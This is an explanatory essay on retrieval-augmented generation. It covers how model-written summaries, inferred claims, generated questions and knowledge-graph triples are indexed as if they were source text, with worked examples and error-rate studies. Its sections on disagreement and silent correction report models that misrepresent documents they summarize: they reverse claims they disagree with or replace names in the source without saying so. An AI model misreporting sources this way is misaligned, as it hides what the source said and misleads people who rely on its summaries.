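# When model-derived inferences are indexed as if they were source facts

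## Source text, derived text and model belief

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model. A program searches a store of passages and gives the best matches to the model along with the question, and the model uses those passages to write its answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis and Perez (2020) described the technique as combining "parametric" memory, which the model acquires in training and holds in its weights, with "non-parametric" memory, which is text kept outside the model. They listed updating a model's knowledge and showing where its answers come from as open problems. An outside store helps with both, since people can replace its passages and look up the one behind an answer.

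Checking an answer against a stored passage helps less if a language model wrote the passage. Many systems now store model-written summaries, inferred statements and questions alongside the original documents or in place of them, and a search can return all of these in the same form. *Source text* is text that came from outside the system and is stored unchanged. *Derived text is* any stored text that a model wrote, whether from source text, other derived text or what it learned in training. The *writer model* produces derived text, and the *reader model* later uses it to answer questions. They may be the same model. *Model belief* is what a model would assert without seeing the source. The term implies nothing about inner experience.

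### From document to answer

Suppose a factory's files contain this invented memo:

> Pump 7 was shut down on 3 March after vibration passed 9 mm/s. The bearing was replaced on 5 March.

Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes the usual pipeline, which starts by splitting documents into passages, or "chunks", of at most a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors and serves as the index. When a technician asks "When did Pump 7 get a new bearing?", the system embeds the question the same way and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Many systems also run a word-matching method called BM25, because embeddings can miss an exact string such as an error code. The top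 passages go into the reader model's prompt, and the model answers "5 March".

In this version everything the reader model receives is source text. There are practical reasons why systems rarely stay that simple.

A passage cut out of its document loses its context. Anthropic's example is a chunk reading "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which names neither the company nor the quarter. Anthropic had a model read the whole document and write 50 to 100 tokens of context to put in front of each chunk. The share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 results fell from 5.7% to 3.7%, and to 2.9% when the word index included the added context too. Anthropic put the cost at $1.02 per million tokens of documents, incurred once, before any queries, and every later query reuses the work. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same case in *M-RAG* for collections that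 people read often, since the expensive model calls happen offline and answering a query takes only a quick lookup.

Derived text can also match a question better than the document does, because a short question may resemble another short question more than it resembles a long passage. Microsoft's *RAG chunk enrichment phase*, a guide for developers, recommends storing titles, summaries, rephrasings and questions that the chunk can answer in the same database row as the chunk's vector.

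Some questions also can't be answered from a single passage. Answering "Which pumps needed two new bearings this year?" might require forty memos. A summary that a model wrote in advance puts the answer in one place. At Airbnb, Bako, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*, had a model turn 2,881 customer-support articles into about 2,700 wiki-style pages. When a procedure was scattered across several articles, the model merged the pieces into one page.

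Derived text is convenient, but that convenience makes checking harder. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, asked people to rate seven systems whose answers ranged from pure quotation to free rewriting. As answers moved toward free rewriting, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, the proportion of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and people took up to three times as long to verify what the citations supported. Those figures concern finished answers. With derived text, the same rewriting happens at an earlier stage, where the person asking doesn't see it.

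### Search key and payload

A stored record supplies a *search key*, the text that the system matches against the question, and a *payload*, the text that it then gives the reader model as evidence. In the simple pipeline, one chunk serves as both. Sun and colleagues separate them. Each of their records holds a short key describing an information need, a fuller "value" containing the evidence, and pointers to the source paragraphs. The system searches only the keys and passes only the values to the reader model.

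An error in a key does different damage from an error in a payload. Suppose a writer model attaches the question "Why did the bearing fail?" to the Pump 7 memo as a key. A search for bearing failures will then return a memo that mentions none. The memo may push a better passage out of the results, but the reader model has the memo's own words and can detect the mismatch. If the payload is "Pump 7 failed because of a worn bearing", the reader model has nothing to compare it with. It will answer that a worn bearing caused the failure, and the answer will score well on *groundedness*, which measures whether the retrieved passages support an answer, not whether the passages are true.

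Airbnb's system relies on this difference. It uses model-written pages to find material, but every quotation must come from a source article, and a script rejects any snippet that does not appear word for word in the article it cites. A stronger model checked all 3,168 links from wiki pages to articles and found about 4% of them dangling, irrelevant or poorly supported. Bako and colleagues argue that a weak link can reduce recall (the system may miss an article) but never the integrity of the evidence. This is true of the quotations, but the advice around them has weaker protection. In 132 real cases, a model acting as judge rated the system's guidance equivalent to human-approved guidance 99.2% of the time, but rated the quotations sufficient to reconstruct that guidance only 83.3% of the time. Bako and colleagues attribute the shortfall to text missing from the articles.

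Text intended only as a search key can also reach the reader model. In LlamaIndex, a widely used framework for building RAG systems, developers can attach metadata to a document. LlamaIndex's *Defining and Customizing Documents* says that the software by default inserts this metadata into both the text for embedding and the text that the language model reads. A developer who stores a model-written summary as metadata only to improve search will therefore also show it to the reader model unless they exclude it. Anthropic's added context raises the same issue. In its worked example, the model-written sentence includes a figure that the chunk lacks, $314 million for the previous quarter. A reader model that receives both can combine them to calculate revenue of about $323 million, a number that rests partly on the filing and partly on another model's sentence about it. Anthropic does advise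 developers to distinguish the context from the chunk when they pass both along.

Separate fields do not guarantee that the payload is source text. In M-RAG, a model writes the values too, and the original wording is stored only for paragraphs that the model failed to cover.

### Copying, compressing, inferring and adding

A writer model can copy words from the memo, compress them by leaving some out, infer something from them, or add something it learned in training. A single sentence often combines these.

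| Stored text | Operation | Relation to the memo |
|---|---|---|
| "The bearing was replaced on 5 March." | Copy | Identical wording |
| "Pump 7 was shut down on 3 March." | Compress | Must be true if the memo is |
| "Vibration passed 8 mm/s." | Infer | Must be true if the memo is |
| "Pump 7 was not running on 4 March." | Infer | Likely, but the memo leaves room for the opposite |
| "Pump 7 failed because of a worn bearing." | Infer, with help from training | Adds a failure and a cause |
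| "Pumps are usually stopped at about this level of vibration." | Add | Absent from the memo, whether or not it is true |

*Entailment* is the relation in which one statement must be true if another is. The memo's statement that vibration passed 9 mm/s entails that it passed 8 mm/s. A conclusion that is merely likely is a *plausible inference*. Psychologists tell the two apart by joining the statements with "but not" and checking whether the result is consistent, as *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* (Maraver, Lapa and colleagues, 2021) describes. If it is consistent, the second statement is not entailed. A karate champion can hit a cinder block but not break it, so "hit" only suggests "broke". Vibration cannot pass 9 mm/s but not 8 mm/s. Pump 7 could have been shut down on 3 March but not left idle on 4 March, if somebody restarted it for a test, so the conclusion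 that it was idle on 4 March is only a plausible inference.

The worn-bearing sentence fails the test more than once. Operators may have shut the pump down as a precaution, before anything failed. The vibration may have come from a misaligned shaft, and the crew may have changed the bearing only because the pump was already open. The memo doesn't describe the old bearing as worn. The sentence still reads naturally because this sequence of events is common in maintenance reports, and a model trained on many such reports will assign it a high probability. The line between inferring and adding is blurry for plausible inferences because their plausibility comes from background knowledge.

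Questions are harder to test because they are neither true nor false. "Why did the bearing fail?" presupposes that the bearing failed, but a check for false statements alone will pass the question even if it didn't.

Compression is usually harmless, but a writer model could shorten the memo to "Pump 7 was shut down on 3 March; the bearing was replaced on 5 March." Both statements are true, but they omit the vibration. The bearing is then the only explanation left for the shutdown, so the next model to read the line is more likely to guess the cause wrongly.

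Worledge and colleagues formally define some of these distinctions. If *Q* is the set of quotes that a sentence *u* cites, a paraphrase carries the same information as its quotes (*Q* ⇔ *u*), and an entailed sentence carries no more than they do (*Q* ⇒ *u*). An "abstractive" sentence may carry more. They group compression with strict deduction, because neither adds a claim, and a guess from the text with a fact from training, because both add one. The last two are worth separating in an index, because an auditor with the memo can see what prompted the guess about 4 March but can't trace the claim about when operators usually stop pumps to any passage.

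Models make both kinds of addition. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, had fact-checkers mark unsupported or distorted spans in summaries of everyday conversations. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one. Roughly 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and a smaller language model were what the researchers call circumstantial inference, against 1% for an older summariser. In one example, a couple argue over who will pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and the summary calls Johnny "their son". The researchers counted additions from world knowledge separately, such as expanding "Biden" to "Joe Biden". They also note that guessing that a patient has diabetes from talk about blood sugar is more serious than guessing at a family tie. These models are old and their rates should not be applied to current ones, but the tendency persists.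 In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of model-written summaries of clinical trials, the measure of unsupported claims had the worst average score of the six quality measures, and all three models regularly introduced claims with no trace in the trial record.

Some commercial tools already record part of this distinction. Microsoft's enrichment service, for example, separates fields that "extract" a value as it appears in the source from fields that "generate" a new one. It does not identify which sentences in a generated summary condense the source, which draw inferences from it, and which add new information.

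### When the model and the source disagree

Suppose the memo had mistakenly given 90 mm/s. A faithful summary would still report 90, perhaps with a note that the figure looks wrong. A writer model might instead record 9, the value it expects, as though it came from the memo.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured whether models summarize documents less faithfully when they disagree with them. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of institutional reports and asked 22 model versions to summarize them. The documents in each pair share a template, but one presents a claim that models agree with as its main finding and the other presents a conflicting claim. Every model in their results was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points under a plain prompt.

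Part of that gap is visible to anyone reading the output, because refusals and hedged wording count as unfaithful. On the safety-related documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed it in 46.9% of cases after a training stage that teaches models to prefer some answers over others. A developer can find the hole a refusal leaves in an index, but a silently reversed summary looks like any other. The experiment is also designed to provoke conflict between the source and the model's beliefs. On political, historical and open scientific questions, where models hold no confident belief, summaries under the plain prompt stayed close to the source, so an ordinary pump memo should be fairly safe.

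In some of these cases the model is right and the document is wrong. Source text can be false because a sensor drifts, a technician writes down the wrong day, or somebody lies. In early 2024 the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team posted two papers about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April several major chatbots were describing it as real, and that some scientists cited the papers. At least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up." A system that stored the papers unchanged would hold false source text, but it would also keep that warning. A summary that kept the symptoms and dropped the warning would be worse. A reader who knows that a statement is source text knows where it came from, but still has to judge whether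 to believe it.

### Source monitoring

People face a version of this problem in their own memories. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out a framework for how people work out where a memory came from, including how fiction gets incorporated into fact. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the everyday example of deciding whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it. On this account, memories carry no label of origin, so people judge the origin from cues. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, a review of brain-imaging studies, lists these cues as perceptual detail, context and traces of the mental work that produced the memory. A memory of something a person saw tends to have more sensory detail than a memory of something they imagined.

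The cues often fail for inferences. Maraver and colleagues showed 120 people sixty sentences like the one about the karate champion, then gave them the sentences again with the key word missing. Those who had tried to memorise them filled in the inferred word ("broke") 49% of the time and the original ("hit") 20%. People can also infer a cause and remember it as something they saw. *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* describes participants who saw a photograph of a waiter mopping up water at a customer's table and later believed they had seen a photograph of the customer spilling it. Replacing "shut down" with "failed because of a worn bearing" is much the same mistake.

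A sentence in a database has no sensory detail showing where it came from, and a model-written sentence can look exactly like one from a memo, so a reader model may have even less evidence of a sentence's origin than a person has of a memory's. But a database can store a label recording that origin, which human memory lacks. Users seem to want such a label. Microsoft's *Best practices* for adding generated content to a search index describes users who expect a citation to show whether it points to verbatim text or to an AI summary. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, apply the 1993 framework directly to the memories of AI agents and require every stored claim to keep a link to the words that support it.

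## Summaries and graphs stored as passages

Some questions can only be answered with facts from several parts of a text. In *RAPTOR*, Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 one such question about a 1,500-word fairy tale: "How does Cinderella find a happy ending?" An ordinary search retrieved passages mostly about her transformation and the ball, and GPT-4 replied that it could not tell. The RAPTOR system retrieved model-written summaries that also covered the glass slipper and the Prince's search, and GPT-4 gave a full answer that included a marriage. The excerpts in the paper don't mention a wedding, so GPT-4 may have supplied the marriage from training, although the researchers had told it to use only the retrieved text.

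RAPTOR indexes its summaries as separate passages, and the reader model receives them as evidence. The system dates from the GPT-3.5 era, but researchers still use it as a baseline in 2026.

### A tree of summaries, searched flat

RAPTOR starts by cutting documents into passages of about 100 tokens and embedding each one. It then groups passages with similar vectors. The grouping method treats the vectors as draws from a mixture of *K* bell-shaped clusters, so that the probability of a vector *x* is

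P(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

where πₖ is the weight of cluster *k*, and μₖ and Σₖ are its centre and spread. A passage can belong to several clusters, which suits text that touches on several topics. To decide how many clusters to use, the program looks for the lowest value of ln(N)·p − 2 ln(L), where *N* is the number of passages, *p* is the number of parameters that the clusters need and *L* measures how well they fit. The first term penalises extra clusters and the second rewards a closer fit.

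Next, a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in the experiments) summarises each cluster, with a prompt to include "as many key details as possible". A cluster has about seven items on average, and the summary is 72% shorter than the text it covers. The program then embeds and clusters the summaries, and the model summarises those clusters. This repeats until no further clustering is possible, producing a tree with source passages at the bottom and increasingly general summaries above them.

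Sarthi and colleagues tried two ways of searching the tree. One starts at the top and follows the best-matching branches down. The other, a flat search, pools every passage and summary and takes the items most similar to the question until it has 2,000 tokens, or about 20 items. The flat search did better in a trial, so they used it for their main results. It ranks items only by similarity, so it treats summaries and original passages alike. Between 18.5% and 57% of the retrieved items were summaries, depending on the dataset and the search method, which would be about four to eleven in a set of 20.

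Sometimes one of those summaries already contains the answer. For a test story about a struggling writer, the question "What is the central theme of the story?" retrieved a summary with the sentence "This story is about the power of human connection". Sarthi and colleagues present it as a success that this sentence is not explicitly in the story and "almost directly answers the question". In effect, the writer model interpreted the story at indexing time, and the reader model only had to repeat the interpretation. That does little harm when the question is about a theme, but it would matter more if the question were why a patient died or who broke a contract.

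### Six faulty summaries

Sarthi and colleagues checked for invented content by sampling 150 items from the trees of 40 stories and comparing them by hand with the text below them in the tree. They found hallucinations in six items, or 4%. Usually the model had added a minor detail, possibly from its training, or had extrapolated wrongly. One summary described two characters, Ajor and Co-Tan, as sisters, which the annotators judged was neither stated nor implied in the underlying passages. None of the errors had spread to higher levels of the tree, and they had no discernible effect on answers. Sarthi and colleagues concluded that hallucination was not a major concern for RAPTOR.

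In *DTCRS*, Luo, Jian and colleagues (2026) repeat this reassurance. They build summary trees with newer models and state that slight hallucinations do not significantly affect the answers, citing Sarthi and colleagues and one earlier paper.

Six cases are too few to support such a strong conclusion. With 6 errors in 150, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 2% to 8%. The evidence that errors don't spread to higher-level summaries is weaker still, because it comes from only the six faulty summaries. If 40% of all such errors did spread, a sample of six would still show no spread about one time in twenty (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05). Sarthi and colleagues give no figures for the effect on answers. The sample also came entirely from stories, where an invented family tie rarely changes the answer to a question about the plot.

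The error rate per summary also understates how often a reader model receives an error. If 4% of summaries are faulty and errors are independent, ten retrieved summaries will include at least one faulty one about 34% of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34), with a range of 18% to 57% across the confidence interval. Errors may well not be independent, since RAPTOR can put the same passage into several clusters, and a passage that the model summarizes wrongly once may be summarized wrongly again. In that case, fewer sets of retrieved summaries would contain an error, but some would contain the same error twice, in what look like separate passages.

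A faulty summary can produce a faulty answer only if the error bears on the question. Searches tend to retrieve text that resembles the question, so someone who asks how Ajor and Co-Tan are related is much more likely than the average user to retrieve the summary that wrongly describes them as sisters. The hand check sampled items at random, so it couldn't measure this effect.

### From passages to a graph

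A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "Pump 7 – has part – bearing", in which the things are nodes and the relation is an edge. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that builds such a graph from documents and then writes summaries of it.

First, a model reads each passage (600 tokens in the paper's experiments) and lists the important entities and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. It can also list claims, such as dates and events. The program then merges entries that share a name, and the model condenses their descriptions into one. A relationship that appears repeatedly becomes a heavier edge in the graph. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, or groups of closely linked nodes, and divides those into smaller communities. The model writes a report on each community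 from the descriptions of its nodes and edges. If those descriptions don't fit in the prompt, it uses the reports on the smaller communities instead.

To answer a question, the program shuffles the reports and splits them into batches. The model drafts a partial answer from each batch and scores the draft's helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program discards drafts that score 0 and passes the rest, highest score first, back to the model, which writes the final answer. The model receives no source passages at this stage. Up to four layers of derived text separate the document from the answer: the extracted descriptions, the merged descriptions, the community reports and the partial answers.

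A model's inference can enter a graph during extraction. Edge and colleagues illustrate extraction with an invented news item in which Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016, and NeoChip's shares have just begun trading on an exchange. From this the model is supposed to extract the relationship "Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded." The news item doesn't mention any end to the ownership, and a parent company can list a subsidiary while keeping most of the shares. The inference is plausible, and the paper presents it as an example of correct extraction. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that extracted relationships and claims may not be explicit in the text, and they class extraction as a form of summarisation. But once the edge is in the graph, it looks the same as an edge that copies a sentence from the source.

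### A generated sentence joined to a source passage

RAPTOR and GraphRAG at least keep their summaries in separate records, but Anthropic's contextual retrieval puts model-written context in front of each chunk and stores the two as one string.

A mistake in the added context can turn a correct passage into false evidence. For example, a chunk from the log for Pump 7 might read "The bearing was replaced on 5 March." If the model that writes the context says the chunk comes from the log for Pump 8, the model that reads it will probably report a repair to Pump 8 and can support the claim with an accurate quotation. A program that checks quotations against the stored string instead of the original file would also accept the generated context as a quotation from the source.

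Anthropic's figures don't show how often this happens, because they measure how many relevant chunks the search misses (as few as 1.9% when a second model reordered the results), not whether the added sentences were correct. The model is given the whole document, which should make gross mistakes rarer than in a summary of scattered passages. But Anthropic reports that adding a general summary of the document to every chunk brought very limited gains, so the benefit seems to come from specifics such as the company and the quarter, where a mistake does the most damage.

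### Error rates in newer systems

In *FIRME*, Zhang, Gao and Shiao (2026) of the investment firm Vanguard tested several graph extractors on earnings calls from 297 large American companies. GraphRAG with GPT-5.4-mini had a hallucination rate of 11.5%. Their own extractor, which must quote evidence for every relationship, had a rate of 5.9% with the same model and 7.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. On calls with Vanguard's investors, the rate with Opus 4.6 was 3.3%. They separately measured how often the model gave an entity the wrong standard name, which was 17% of the time with GraphRAG, 22% with their own extractor on GPT-5.4-mini, and 3% with that extractor on Opus 4.6.

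These rates leave out the kind of error in the NeoChip example. Zhang and colleagues count a relationship as hallucinated if its quoted evidence is missing from the source or if the entity it points to is missing from that evidence. They say they did not separately check whether the relation follows from the text. The claim that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until it went public would pass, because its quoted evidence appears in the source and contains both names.

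*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) does cover that error, for a research assistant that builds a graph as it reads. The paper analyzed 6,014 extracted triples and found 2.4% faulty. Of all the triples, 0.65% had no grounding, 0.27% distorted the meaning, and 1.48% were relations connected to the evidence but not directly stated in it. The paper argues that this last group does little harm in its system because these relations prompt further searches, which often confirm them, but a finished index does not prompt those searches.

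Even a low error rate produces many faulty edges in a large graph. The graph that GraphRAG built from about a million tokens of podcast transcripts had 20,691 edges. About 500 of them would be faulty at a 2.4% error rate, and about 2,400 at 11.5%. The usual safeguard, according to *TripleGrader* (2026), is to have people check each triple against its source sentence. At a minute per edge, checking the podcast graph would take about 345 hours. Without such a review, the errors are hard to notice. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports that GraphRAG and similar systems don't monitor their separate stages, so an extraction failure goes unnoticed until it causes a wrong answer.

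Some of these errors come from a model's background knowledge. *GraphMERT* (2025) scored medical graphs against the source passage alone and against the passage together with general truth. The score of the graph extracted by a language model improved more under the second rule, which the researchers take as evidence that the model relied heavily on background knowledge. Other errors arise because a model extracts relations from one passage at a time. *LinearRAG* (2025) found that nothing reconciles the results across the collection, which leads to redundant and contradictory edges. It therefore extracts no relations. Its graph records only which entities occur in which sentences and passages, and the search returns the passages.

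Published error rates for summaries depend heavily on the test. Vectara, a company, runs a widely used leaderboard on which models summarise articles and a detection model checks the summaries for unsupported content. In August 2025 the leading models had error rates of about 0.6% to 1.1%, according to a copy of the table at Ecosyste.ms. Vectara then introduced a harder set of articles. On that set, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 10.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 10.6% in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026). Because the articles changed, the tenfold difference doesn't show that models got worse. The detector also makes mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers say they built a second method because such detectors are limited. In that method, a model judges summaries using examples labelled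 by people.

Ten summaries would include at least one faulty one about 10% of the time at a 1% error rate, and about 65% of the time at a 10% rate. Neither test closely matches what happens in an index, because both use single articles, while RAPTOR and GraphRAG merge text from many places.

### Silent correction

Most hallucinations make a summary less accurate about the world, but *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a kind that corrects errors in the source. In its example, a student's essay describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model asked to summarise the essay places him in ancient China, which is correct but misreports what the student wrote.

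To measure this, they replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones. In "hard" swaps, GPT-4o chose a substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. In "soft" swaps, a program added random noise to the name's vector and took the nearest word. They then gave eight models the altered texts with the instruction "Summarize the given text." A program counted a correction if the summary contained the original name and not the substitute.

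GPT-4o corrected 2.1% of hard-swapped names and 5.4% of soft-swapped names. These rates count all swapped names, including the roughly four-fifths that didn't appear in the summaries in either form. The correction rate among names that did appear, which can be calculated from the published counts, is much higher.

| Model | Soft swaps corrected, all names | Soft, names mentioned | Hard swaps corrected, all names | Hard, names mentioned |
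|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 41% | 3.54% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 33% | 2.53% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 32% | 2.11% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.78% | 20% | 1.86% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.88% | 6% | 1.52% | 5% |

The hard swaps are better evidence of whether a model overrides its source. The soft method replaces even a name of several words with a single word, which can look like a typing error, and a model that fixes it isn't necessarily overriding the source. The larger models corrected more, probably because they had learned more of the facts, so it is risky to assume that a stronger writer model will fix the problem, although all of these models are now old.

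Some of the corrections may need no outside knowledge, because a model can restore a swapped name from the text itself if the original survives elsewhere in it. When Li and colleagues left out repeated names, the correction rate for hard swaps near the start of a text fell from 4.39% to 1.67% of all names. Their comparison by position also needs care, because GPT-4o rarely mentioned names from late in a text. It corrected 11.8% of soft swaps in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% in the last quarter, but among the names it mentioned, the rates were 41% and 21%.

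When Li and colleagues told the models to use only the given text and not their own knowledge, the rate of correction fell by about half. The instruction adds only one line to a prompt, but the remaining corrections still end up in the index.

The models in Zahraei and colleagues' experiment reversed claims that contradicted their own positions. Li and colleagues' swaps involve ordinary names, so the problem isn't limited to contested topics. A lawyer who searches indexed summaries for a contract that names the wrong party may not find it, because the model that wrote the summary has replaced the wrong name with the right one. A fact-checker comparing the summary with an encyclopedia would also miss the change.

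The other, worse consequence arises because a writer model has no sure way to tell a recent change from an error. If a company has changed its chief executive since the model was trained, the new name in a press release conflicts with what the model learned, just as a wrong name would. A model that "corrects" the name would put an outdated fact into a store meant to keep answers up to date. Li and colleagues tested only false substitutes, not true updates like this one.

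### What summaries do better

Despite these errors, summaries answer some questions that passages answer badly. Edge and colleagues compared GraphRAG with ordinary retrieval on the podcast transcripts and a collection of news articles, using 125 broad questions for each, such as how guests perceive the impact of privacy laws. A model compared the answers in pairs. It rated answers from the systems that covered the whole collection as more comprehensive in 72% to 83% of comparisons, and answers from ordinary retrieval as more direct. The systems that covered the whole collection also made more factual claims, 31 to 34 per answer against 25 or 26 for ordinary retrieval.

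The count does not distinguish false claims from true ones. Edge and colleagues did not compare fabrication rates, which they acknowledge as a gap. They also argue that plain retrieval misleads in its own way on broad questions, because it presents a few retrieved facts as if they summed up the collection. An answer built from 20 accurate passages out of 3,000 can misrepresent the collection even if every sentence in it is true.

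Storing the summaries mainly saves money. Edge and colleagues compared GraphRAG with summarising the source passages afresh for every question, without a graph, and found no statistically significant difference in the number of claims in the answers. But GraphRAG's most general reports contained less than 3% as many tokens as the source passages, so each question was far cheaper to answer.

The benefit shrinks for narrower questions. With the reader model and the search method held constant, adding RAPTOR's tree raised accuracy on a reading test called QuALITY from 54.9% to 56.6%. RAPTOR's best-known result on that test, a jump from 62.3% to 82.6%, compares RAPTOR running on GPT-4 with an earlier system running on a much smaller model. Luo and colleagues found that summary trees help with questions that draw on several parts of a document. The trees didn't help with yes-or-no questions or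 questions whose answer is a phrase in the text, and sometimes made results worse. The researchers' system therefore classifies each question first and builds a tree only when the question needs one.

A system can also organise a collection without storing any conclusions in advance. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes its summaries after the question arrives. It reads every document with the question in view and notes what each one contributes, then rereads them all in light of the notes on the others. In the paper's example from *Dracula*, a newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel, and only the captain's log, a separate document, reveals who it was. A summary of the newspaper article written in advance could easily omit the corpse or guess its identity, whereas a second reading can connect it to the log. The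 system then returns to the original documents to fill in a table or other structure suited to the question. On two tests of reasoning over large collections, it beat the strongest of nine rivals, which included RAPTOR, by 20 and 8.4 percentage points.

Because this system rereads the originals, it can correct a bad note from the first reading in the second. A designer who wants to keep stored summaries can get part of that protection by using them only to find passages, as Airbnb does. But the system reads each document three times for every question, so a company that expects thousands of questions about the same archive has a strong reason to write the summaries once and store them.

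## Generated questions and inferred statements in the index

Summaries help most with broad questions. Searches for a single fact often fail because the query and the document use different words. Someone who searches for "weather in Washington DC" may need a passage that lists temperatures and rainfall but never uses the word "weather". A model can guess what people will ask about each passage, and the system can store those guesses in the index. A model can also restate what the passage says or implies in words closer to a user's. Both methods add derived text to the index, and systems differ in whether they pass it to the reader model.

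### Questions as extra search terms

Nogueira, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced doc2query in *Document Expansion by Query Prediction*. They trained a model to produce a query from a passage, using about 500,000 pairs of real search queries and relevant passages. They then used the model to generate ten queries for every passage in a collection and appended them to the passage before building an ordinary word index. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the first relevant passage always ranks first, 50 if it always ranks second and 0 if it never makes the top ten. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, the score rose from 18.4 to 21.5.

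Leaving aside common words such as "the", 69% of the words in the generated queries already occurred in the passage, and repeating a word gives it more weight in the index. The other 31% were new and let the passage match searches that it would otherwise miss. Appending both kinds worked better than appending only the copied words, which gave a score of 19.7, or only the new ones, which gave 18.8.

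Nogueira and colleagues put no markup between the original text and the predicted queries. This hardly matters in a search engine that returns a ranked list of documents. But if a developer uses the same method for RAG and stores each expanded passage as one string, the reader model will receive ten generated questions along with the source text.

Many of these questions have no answer in the passage. *Doc2Query--* (Gospodinov, MacAvaney and Macdonald, 2023) gives the example of a passage that describes barley as one of the first cultivated grains, now grown widely and a staple in Tibet. From this passage, a model trained to predict queries produced "where does barley originate" and "where was barley first grown and eaten". The passage answers neither, and the researchers rated both 1 on a relevance scale from 0 to 3. They call such questions hallucinated, although these two contain no false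 claims about barley.

Their remedy is a filter. A second model gives each generated question *q* a score s(q, d) for its relevance to the passage *d*, and the program appends only the questions for which

s(q, d) ≥ t

where *t* is a threshold. The best results came from generating 80 questions per passage and keeping the top-scoring 30% across the whole collection. Mean reciprocal rank rose from 27.9 to 32.3, an improvement of 16%, and the index shrank by 33%.

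Kuo, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Doc2Query++*, tried the filter on five other collections, with both word search and embedding search. It made the ranking worse in nine of the ten comparisons, usually by a small margin. They suggest that the filter suits data like its training data and generalizes poorly.

Appending questions can also hurt embedding search, because an embedding model represents the whole string as one vector, and the questions can blur the passage's own meaning. Lei, Lipka and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on ranking quality in *RL-Index* using nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top of the first ten results. Doc2query's questions lowered the score from 23.3 to 18.8 with a strong embedding model from the Qwen family, but raised it slightly with an older embedding model.

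Doc2Query++ avoids the blurring by keeping the vectors of the questions in an index of their own, with each question linked to its document. A document's score is then

S(d) = (1 − α) · Sₜ(d) + α · S_q(d)

where Sₜ is the similarity between the user's query and the document, S_q is the similarity between the query and the closest of that document's generated questions, and α sets the balance (0.5 in the main experiments). The separate index beat both appending and using no questions on all five collections, by 2.6% to 12.1% over the runner-up. On a collection of financial questions, appending lowered nDCG@10 from 33.2 to 32.2, and the separate index raised it to 36.9. For word search, Kuo and colleagues still append.

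They separated the questions to improve the ranking, but the design also makes it easy to keep the questions out of the reader model's input, since the search returns documents. *Bridging the Question-Answer Gap in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a stricter version called HyPE. Its index stores each generated question's vector with the original chunk but leaves out the question's text, so a search can't return it. HyPE doesn't filter its questions, and each one counts equally.

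### What a question takes for granted

A presupposition is something that a question takes for granted. Every direct answer to "Why did Pump 7's bearing fail?" accepts that the bearing failed, whether the answer is "It was worn" or "Nobody greased it". The only way to avoid accepting it is to object to the question. Here are four questions that a model might plausibly write for the Pump 7 memo:

| Generated question | Presupposition | Support in the memo |
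|---|---|---|
| "When was Pump 7's bearing replaced?" | Somebody replaced the bearing | Stated |
| "What level of vibration caused the shutdown?" | Vibration caused the shutdown | Likely, but the memo gives only the order of events |
| "How long was Pump 7 out of service?" | The pump went back into service | None |
| "Why did Pump 7's bearing fail?" | The bearing failed | None |

Published examples contain similar slips. One passage in Nogueira and colleagues' paper describes the Delaware River flowing through Philadelphia and New Jersey into Delaware Bay. Their model predicted the query "what river flows through delaware", which presupposes that a river flows through the state of Delaware, but the passage doesn't mention the state. Kuo and colleagues' system wrote a question about "investors with fluctuating income streams" for a forum post that mentions dividends and student loans but no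 fluctuating income. That system deliberately adds words the document lacks to help the document match more searches.

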